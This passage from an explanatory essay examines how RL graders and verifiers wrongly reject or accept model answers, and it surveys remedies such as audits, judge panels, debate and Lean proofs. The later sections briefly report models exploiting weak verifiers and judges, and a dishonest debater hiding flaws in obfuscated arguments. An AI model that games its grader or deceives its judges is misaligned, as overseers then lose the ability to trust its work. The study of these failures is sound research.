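Hu and colleagues' remedy, Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, gives more credit to rare correct strategies. A language model reads all the answers to a problem and groups them by their main strategy, ignoring superficial differences. Training then weights each answer's advantage inversely to the size of its group. If five correct answers use algebra and one uses a geometric argument, the geometric one is reinforced more strongly than any of the algebraic ones. On mathematics, physics and medical reasoning tests, the method consistently improved pass@k without lowering pass@1. This suggests that ordinary training had left the model underusing correct strategies it was capable of.

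Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, had tried a similar idea. They compare ordinary training to a teacher who gives full marks to every student with the right answer and pays no attention to how they got it. For more than 80% of the questions they examined, they found no statistically significant relationship between how different two answers were and how different their rewards were. Their method divides an answer's reward R by a measure of how much it resembles the others:

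adjusted reward = R / (1 + S)

S is the sum of an answer's similarities to the other answers in its group. Suppose a model writes six correct answers. Five are near copies, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the sixth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Each copy has an S of 4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.9 and gets 1/(1 + 3.9), or about 0.20. The sixth has an S of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40, about twice as much.

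Average accuracy across five mathematics tests rose modestly, from 54.8% to 56.7% with one training method and from 56.0% to 58.2% with another. Some of the tests are very small. The 2024 AIME, a high school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the rise from 30.0% to 36.7% amounts to two more correct answers. Chen and colleagues used only one small model and groups of six answers. They measured similarity with a separate model, which may not detect when two solutions use the same idea.

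Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They then scored the similarity of each pair of answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but in 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. When the models picked their words using a method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

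Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These figures need a human comparison. Random pairs of responses mostly answer different requests, so they are bound to be less alike, and Jiang and colleagues say these pairs aren't a matched baseline. If 50 people wrote metaphors about time, quite a few would probably choose a river too. The study also doesn't establish why the models agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output, and neither explanation involves a grader.

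Their findings on graders are more relevant. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, for 31,250 judgements in total. Reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality but people disagreed about which they liked. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because any grader finds it hard to rank answers that differ only slightly in quality. But a reward model gives each answer a single number, so even if readers are evenly split between two answers, training on those numbers can still push the model towards one of them.

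### When models keep their variety

Narrowing isn't inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, then

C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a survey question. Their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The ratio of the model's figure to the human one is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

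Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models on three large surveys of public opinion. Three of the models started with median ratios of human to model variety between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough real people's answers, all four came close to 1 on every survey. The researchers repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs were in structure. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people did. Training moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below.

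They also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution of answers to the model's. As the model's distribution approaches the human one, KL approaches zero, and so must the difference in variety between human and model answers.

But this training had no grader. The models copied examples, and if 10% of people gave an unusual answer, about 10% of the examples contained it. Reinforcement learning trains models toward the highest reward, so they keep giving an unusual answer only as far as the reward allows. Skobelev and colleagues say that more preference data doesn't remove the narrowing built into preference training, including the raters' typicality bias. The earlier research they cite is mixed. In one study, training on human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful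 difference to variety when models followed general instructions. In another, some families of models lost most of their variety before preference training began.

### Telling the two kinds of narrowing apart

A method can disappear because the grader rejects it, or because another correct method crowds it out. A simplified version of reinforcement learning shows the difference. The model keeps a score for each kind of answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The average push on a score is

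p × (r − r̄)

where p is the share of answers of that kind, r is their reward and r̄ is the average reward for all answers. The p is there because a common kind of answer comes up more often, so training pushes it more often. Suppose half of the model's answers use a familiar method and are right, 20% use an unfamiliar method and are right, and 30% are wrong.

| Kind of answer | Share | Push from an accurate grader | Push from a grader that rejects the unfamiliar method |
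|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, right | 50% | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Unfamiliar method, right | 20% | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.21 | −0.15 |

With the accurate grader, training pushes both correct methods up, but at first it pushes the familiar one two and a half times as hard. Both gain share from wrong answers until few of those are left. Suppose the familiar method reaches 70% of answers, the unfamiliar one 25% and wrong answers 5%. The pushes are then +0.035, +0.0125 and −0.0475. A kind of answer gains share only if its push is above the average for all answers, which is now about 0.025. The unfamiliar method therefore starts to shrink, even though the grader has never marked it wrong. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the most common correct method can crowd out the others in this way.

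When the grader rejects the unfamiliar method, the model starts using that method less at once, and the decline doesn't slow when the model stops giving wrong answers. This happens even if the unfamiliar method is better, as in the earlier example where a method that was right 60% of the time replaced one that was right 90% of the time. Training with an accurate grader would favour the better method there, at least if the model tried it often enough.

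A method may vanish because the grader wrongly rejected it or because a more common method crowded it out, and its disappearance alone doesn't show which happened. The remedies for one don't work on the other. Chen and colleagues' formula cuts the reward of an unusual correct answer less than it cuts the rewards of near copies, but if the grader has given the unusual answer 0, its adjusted reward is 0/2.5, which is still 0. Hu and colleagues' bonus doesn't help either, because it goes to strategies that the grader has already accepted. If their weights also applied to rejected answers, training would discourage a wrongly rejected rare method more strongly than a common mistake. Correcting the grader would fix the wrongful rejection, but it wouldn't stop a common method from crowding out a rare one.

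### How far students and policies are alike

The evidence from schools supports the idea that learners move towards what earns marks. It is a poor guide to how quickly or completely a model would do so, because students and models respond to marks differently.

Students decide how to respond to a mark, and they may be curious, proud or stubborn as well as keen to pass. Lowen challenged his mark. A student can also give the examiner the expected answer and go on believing something else. Alderson remembers copying out notes on 20 topics in British history and memorising the eight that his teacher expected to come up in the exam, six of which did. He got high marks and says that he remembers nothing of what he learned. The exam had strong washback on his preparation but may have barely affected his thinking about history.

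The closest thing a policy has to these other motives is the penalty that many developers impose for moving too far from the original model. When reward and penalty are optimally balanced, a grader that always gives one method 1 and another 0 divides the rejected method's odds relative to the accepted one by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, those odds fall by a factor of about 2.7, so the model still uses the rejected method fairly often. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost never uses it.

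Students can also learn to avoid something without trying it. If a teacher warns the class that examiners dislike jokes, or a rubric makes the five-paragraph essay look safe, nobody writes satire. In reinforcement learning, a grader can reject only what the model writes. A method is therefore not directly penalized until the model tries it, but it can't be rewarded until then either. If a model uses a method in 1% of its answers and writes eight answers to each question, the method appears in only about 8% of these sets of eight. At 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1%.

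Reinforcement learning can make a method less likely even if the model never produces it during training. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some answers more likely leaves less probability for the rest. The same network also produces every answer, so making one unusual argument less likely may do the same to others. A student can learn a new method from a book, but a model in reinforcement learning has to produce the method itself unless developers show it examples in a separate stage of training.

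Teachers are another difference between human students and models. In the TOEFL study and the Vietnamese interviews, the effect of a test or rubric depended on what teachers did with it. No one softens or exaggerates a reward before it reaches a policy, so its effects should be more uniform. Developers still make some of the choices that a school makes. If they train mostly on mathematics and programming because answers are easy to check, they resemble the Colorado schools that gave up science for tested subjects. That kind of narrowing would happen even with a perfect grader.

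Schools also have many learners, so if one pupil gives up an odd way of subtracting, another may keep using it, and a teacher who likes it may pass it on. But a developer trains one model and runs many copies of it, so a method lost in training is missing from every copy. Other developers' models might still have it, though Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that these models often behave similarly.

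## Can wrong rejections be found and reversed?

To restore a method that training has removed, developers first have to discover that the grader was wrong to reject it. A wrongly rejected answer gets the same 0 as a real mistake, so the marks alone don't reveal the error. Once the model stops writing the rejected answer, developers can re-mark it only if someone kept the model's early attempts.

### What the marks can't show

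Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of training, with every question, answer, mark and change to the model, is not enough to show whether the verifier accepted a wrong answer. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on marks from an automatic verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, X and Y. Both may be correct, or Y may be an error that the verifier missed. Both get a mark of 1 in either case, so training goes the same way and leaves the same record, and no program that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart.

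A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still can't tell from the record which ones they are. The same record would fit if the correct and incorrect accepted answers were swapped, so no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

The proofs assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so they cover only wrong acceptances. But the argument about the record also applies to wrong rejections. A rejected answer gets 0 whether or not it is correct, so training proceeds the same way.

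Developers usually know something that isn't in the record. Anyone who knows that 1/2 equals 0.5 can repair the character matcher in the die example. TinyV, the small model that rechecks a checker's rejections, uses the same kind of knowledge. Correct answers rejected for their form are therefore the easiest to rescue.

For harder cases, Moya and colleagues get the missing knowledge from audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. The obvious next step is to make the errors that the audits find less likely. But the same network produces every answer, so this can make correct answers less likely too, as it did at first in one of their simulations. Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of the adjustment that would change how often the verifier accepts answers. If the verifier never rejects correct work, then

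accepted answers = correct answers + accepted errors

The correction leaves the left side alone, so whatever it takes from the errors goes to the correct answers.

They tested this on a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

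If the verifier also rejects correct work, fixing the accepted errors can hide a loss elsewhere. Moya and colleagues point out that total correctness then has an extra term:

correct answers = accepted answers − accepted errors + rejected correct answers

Some invented numbers show the danger.

| Per 100 answers | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 50 | 62 |
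| Accepted but wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Rejected but correct | 20 | 5 |
| Rejected and wrong | 20 | 30 |
| **All correct answers** | **70** | **67** |

The verifier now accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but the model gives correct answers less often. Someone who audited only the accepted answers would see the improvement and miss the decline.

Developers would therefore have to audit rejected answers as well, and how many audits they need depends on how rare wrong rejections are. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of one mathematics checker's rejections were wrong. At that rate, five random audits have a 91% chance of finding at least one wrong rejection. If only one rejection in 1,000 wrongly dismisses a good but unfamiliar method, 1,000 audits have a 63% chance of finding such a case. An auditor can reverse the rejection of an answer that is unconventional in form, method or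 conclusion, but only if the auditor can judge it better than the grader did.

Gupta and Joshi found in their survey that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, which suggests another reason to check for both. In one study they describe, language models wrote new tests to catch faulty programs that the old tests had missed, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

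### Asking more judges

Expert audits are expensive, so a developer might have several models mark each answer and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The key for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics:

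effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even with access to the correct answers.

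Disagreement among the models also didn't flag every possible error. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and their verdict contradicted the key on 29 of them. In some of these cases the models may have been right and most of the people wrong, but counting votes can't settle that.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models.

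These correlations show roughly how many wrong rejections a second judge could reverse. Suppose each of two judges rejects 10% of correct answers. If their errors have correlation ρ, the second judge also rejects a fraction 0.1 + 0.9ρ of the correct answers the first rejected.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Wrong rejections the second judge would reverse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.07 | 84% |
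| 0.56 | 40% |

The calculation is only illustrative, because Hossain and colleagues pooled all kinds of error and the small models made many more mistakes than the leading ones. A small model's dissent can justify having a person review an answer, but it is weak evidence that the mark should change. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of the three models above.

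A second judge can reverse a rejection caused by the first judge's personal quirk, which is usually about form and sometimes about method. A second judge helps least when an answer contradicts something all the judges learned from the same kind of text.

### Appeals and re-marking

Exam candidates can decide which rejected answers to challenge. Daniel Lowen, Michael Galligan and the Maryland teacher Kevin Keegan each found a fault that the testing company had missed.

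An appeal of this kind takes the examiner little work, because the candidate who knows why the answer is right looks for the error. But candidates can do this only if they see the questions and the answer key. A New York law of 1979 forced testing companies to disclose both, and students in the state soon found faults in the SAT.

Re-marking an exam script can correct a narrower range of errors than challenging the answer key. Since 2016, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, has told exam boards to change a mark on review only if the original marker made an error, and not because another examiner would have chosen a different but equally reasonable mark. A reviewer can therefore restore marks for a valid method if the marking scheme allows for it, but a reviewer who correctly applies a flawed scheme will uphold the wrong mark.

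The rule also leaves much ordinary disagreement in place. Exam boards audit their markers by slipping in scripts that senior examiners have already marked. In *Marking Consistency Metrics: An Update* (2018), Ofqual used such scripts to estimate how often candidates get the grade that the senior examiners would give. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Grades that differ may be higher or lower than the senior examiners', and the figures don't separate unconventional answers from the rest.

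Examiners can also look for wrong answer keys without waiting for a complaint. Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, simulated a computerised adaptive test, which chooses questions to suit each candidate's ability. They gave eight questions the wrong key, ran the test ten times with 1,200 simulated candidates per run, and flagged questions that looked suspicious on three statistics at once. This method caught 68 of the 80 miskeyed cases, or 85%, and wrongly flagged none in 14,640 checks of correctly keyed questions. The hardest of the eight questions accounted for seven of the twelve misses.

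The simulation assumed that stronger candidates were more likely to know the right answer and so lose the mark. The pyramid question did not fit that assumption, which is why Wainer found no sign of the error in its statistics. The method should work well for a clerical error in the answer key, but badly for a mistake that most strong candidates share with the examiner.

Markers may also judge work differently when they know who produced it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes two university mathematics competitions whose official juries marked proofs written by AI. The Putnam jury knew that AI had written them, but the Miklós Schweitzer jury did not. Blind marking removes prejudice against the author, but it does not remove prejudice against unusual arguments.

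A model can't appeal its grades during training, but developers could review the rejected answers it gives repeatedly. If a model gives the same rejected answer in 14 of 16 attempts, either it keeps making the same mistake or the answer key is wrong, and a person could check which. This review would miss a correct method that appears only once in 1,000 attempts.

### Comparing scripts without a rubric

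Comparative judgement uses no marking scheme. A judge reads two scripts and says which is better, and many judges' choices together produce a ranking. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927, and modern versions usually estimate each script's score with the Bradley-Terry model.

The case for comparative judgement is strongest for questions that invite unpredictable answers. For *The Problem of Assessing Problem Solving* (2015), Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis asked examiners to write a school mathematics paper without having to produce a marking scheme. The examiners wrote less structured questions that demanded more problem solving than usual. A marking scheme can therefore restrict unconventional work before pupils see the paper, because examiners avoid questions whose answers they can't list. About 750 pupils took the paper, and experts ranked their work by comparative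 judgement. The results did well on the study's measures of agreement and validity.

Comparing scripts in pairs can also show where judges disagree. A script that is two points behind another should win only 12% of their comparisons. If a script keeps beating much stronger ones and losing to much weaker ones, its score averages the opposing views of judges who admire it and judges who don't. An examiner can then review such scripts, which a rubric total would not identify.

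Comparative judgement takes time, however. If each of 750 scripts appears in ten comparisons, judges must make 3,750 comparisons. Their own tastes also influence their choices. Developers fit reward models to raters' choices in much the same way, and Zhang and colleagues found that those choices favour familiar text. Comparative judgement can give credit to an essay or solution whose method the rubric left out if the judges recognise its quality, but it won't help when they disbelieve a correct conclusion.

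### Telling graders to credit other methods

Developers who keep the marking scheme can tell the grader not to apply it too literally. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs and compared five sets of instructions for the model that graded them. Two sets differed mainly in how they treated unexpected methods. Both told the grader to match the steps of a valid alternative to equivalent parts of the scheme and award the marks. The flexible version also told it not to deduct marks for skipping a step that the alternative didn't need, while the strict version told it to penalise any omitted step automatically.

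They compared each version with human marks for 438 solutions to 22 problems. First they subtracted the average mark for each problem, since a grader that is equally harsh on every solution does no harm in this kind of training. The strict version was off by 1.21 points on average and the flexible version by 1.43, so they trained with the strict one.

This result fits Ma and colleagues' finding that weaker graders do better under strict instructions. But it doesn't show how either version treats valid alternatives, because Qu and colleagues didn't report those separately. If the strict version took three points off one solution in 20 for using an unexpected method, that would add only about 0.15 points to its average error, and more accurate marks for the other 19 could easily offset it.

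Some of Qu and colleagues' marking schemes list a second route. One geometry scheme gives points for a main approach and for a direct calculation with angles. A pupil or model that takes a third route still depends on the grader's judgement. Qu and colleagues also dropped problems on which none of the model's attempts succeeded. This saves computing time but removes the cases most likely to expose a scheme that rejects good work.

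Changing a grader's instructions mostly trades wrong rejections for wrong acceptances, or the reverse. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one grader several sets of instructions and tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems. Half of the solutions had the right final answer. The table gives the share of right answers the grader rejected. The share of wrong answers it accepted can be calculated from the published figures because the solutions were evenly split.

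| Instructions | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25% | 54% |
| Written for proofs | 33% | 44% |
| Written for olympiad proofs, very strict | 84% | 8% |
| Written for proofs, with a rubric | 23% | 7% |
| Written for proofs, after training on human verdicts | 83% | 10% |

Not all of these rejections are wrong, since some of the solutions will have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Under the very strict instructions, the grader rejected 13% of complete proofs that people had judged correct. Only the rubric reduced both kinds of error, probably because it included the answer. Training the grader to agree with human verdicts made it better at judging proofs, but it also rejected far more solutions with right answers.

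Flexible instructions are cheap, and they can rescue an unexpected method when the grader is able to follow it. They can't supply that ability.

### Letting the author argue back

Lowen persuaded ETS by demonstrating his answer, and debate gives an AI system a similar chance to change a judge's mind. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

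The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters disagree, not solve the problem. On the pyramid question, the debater for five faces would point to the two angles that add up to 180°, and the debater for seven would have to say which angle is wrong. A judge who had expected seven could check the disputed angle and change the verdict.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by picking the most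 convincing of several drafts.

The debaters in that study could quote the story, which gave judges solid evidence to weigh. With an unfamiliar proof, the judge can see the whole text but lacks the skill to assess it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) covered both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when they had no such advantage. In the 2026 trial by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, debate reduced a model's exploitation of a weak judge in mathematics. That trial provides evidence about wrong answers the judge accepted, but little about correct answers it rejected.

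Persuasion can help a wrong answer too, especially when nobody argues against it. The 2024 study also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, as happens when a system lets authors defend rejected work without an opponent. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges were convinced of the wrong one more often in consultancy than in debate.

A convincing defence should raise a judge's confidence in an answer only to the extent that correct answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. The table shows how confident a judge should be that an answer is correct after hearing a convincing defence, assuming 80% of correct answers come with one.

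| Judge's confidence beforehand | 10% of wrong answers have a convincing defence | 40% do | 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 1% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

If a model can defend wrong answers as convincingly as right ones, its arguments should not change a judge's mind. Even a good defence leaves a judge far from convinced if they were nearly certain that the answer was wrong. Debate is therefore better at reversing rejections caused by an unfamiliar method than those caused by a conclusion the judge strongly disbelieved.

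*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it. A judge who protects against this by distrusting long arguments will also reject long arguments that are sound.

Critiques written by models mostly help people find faults rather than wrong rejections. In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. A critic used in grading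 therefore needs a person or another model to answer its objections.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof does not depend on persuading anyone. Its author writes every definition and step in a language such as Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of whether the method is familiar or the conclusion is popular. Formal proof can therefore overturn the wrongful rejection of an unconventional conclusion, which the other remedies can rarely do.

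The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis shows why that matters. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had improved it only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could bring the exponent below 2 and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

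*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method for solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Earlier work had shown how to turn 3SUM into multiplying long, thin grids of numbers when only a few entries of the result matter. Standard fast multiplication computes every entry. The new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed.

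Timing the new method could not have confirmed this result. Ignoring constant factors, the method saves a factor of n^0.0008, which is under 2% for a list of a billion numbers. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the method was twice as fast. Only the proof could persuade a grader who believed the hypothesis. Claude also checked the paper's main results in Lean, and within the month *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave a shorter argument for people to read.

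Most unconventional work doesn't yet come with a proof that software can check. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* put the computing cost of all ten at roughly $2,000. In October the company released 722 manuscripts, and the Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% came with checkable code. The other 400 or so depend on human readers or later formalisation. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the cost of some recent systems for writing formal proofs at more than $50 per problem, which is affordable for a major theorem but not for millions of answers in training. Essays and medical advice can't be formalised in this way.

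### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the computer proved that something was wrong. The versions overlap, so these figures aren't error rates.

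Some faults make a problem too easy. If a translator leaves out a condition or writes conditions that contradict each other, a model can pass without proving the intended theorem. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask.

Other faults lead to wrong rejections. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A translator might mistakenly write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers. This is false, since the left side is 3 when a = 2 and b = 3, so no proof of it can pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

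People can look for such faults by trying to prove results that should be out of reach. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports that an AI agent spent several hours trying to prove a stronger result than the researchers thought reachable, since success might have exposed a mistake in their definitions. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used a similar check, inviting an AI auditor to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. Both checks treat a surprising success as a sign of error. They would also have flagged the 3SUM result, so someone still has to read the statement to decide whether a surprising proof comes from a mistake or is a real discovery.

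Even that reading can go wrong if the reader expects particular wording. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks and notes that one statement may have several faithful translations into Lean. A grader that compared each translation with a single reference version could reject a correct one because it was written differently, as the character matcher did with "1/2".
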